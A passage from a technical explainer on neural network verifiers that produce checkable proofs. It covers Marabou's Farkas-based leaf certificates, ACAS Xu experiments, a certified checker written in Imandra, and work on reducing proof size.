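The check doesn't depend on how the search chose its splits or slopes, or on the order in which it processed the boxes. If a bug in the search produced a wrong bound, the check would fail. The checker can also avoid rounding by using exact fractions, because every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. These fractions grow longer with every layer, which slows the arithmetic, but each leaf needs only one calculation and no optimisation.

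The result still concerns the exact formula. To cover the deployed network as well, the proved bound must include a margin for the network's rounding errors.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such records to Marabou, which splits neurons and solves linear programs. They illustrate the method with a network that has inputs x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, the second receives −2 times the first neuron's output, and the network's output is that of the second neuron. To prove that this output can't lie between 0.25 and 0.5, the search needs three leaves:

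- **First neuron inactive:** x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **First active, second inactive:** the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- **Both active:** the second neuron's input would have to be at least 0, but it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

In a larger network, finding such a contradiction can take a lot of work, but checking it is easy. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear equations and limits has no solution, then some weighted sum of the equations has no solution within those limits. Marabou stores the weights for each leaf, and the checker computes the sum and confirms that no values within the limits satisfy it. The checker also confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron and that any additional deductions follow from a fixed list of rules.

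Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 problems with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In 113 cases, Marabou reported that no counterexample existed, and its proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves and fully confirmed 97 of the 113 proofs. Isac and colleagues then gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's 113 answers were therefore correct despite the errors in some of its proofs.

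Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than the original search. The full slowdown is probably larger, because Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs. The proofs also don't cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search starts.

The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, which raised doubts about its rounding and correctness. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs. The new version has formal guarantees, including a proof of the Farkas lemma it relies on.

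Proof size is another obstacle. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof may need a separate argument for each of a huge number of leaves. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property had a proof of manageable size, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes current proofs as extremely large, partly because verifiers record many intermediate results that the final proof may not need. Its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) tries to shorten proofs by using a simplified version of the network.

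Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have also published a method for generating and checking proofs with Matthew Dwyer in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues cite this growing body of research and say they want the competition to require proofs in the longer term.
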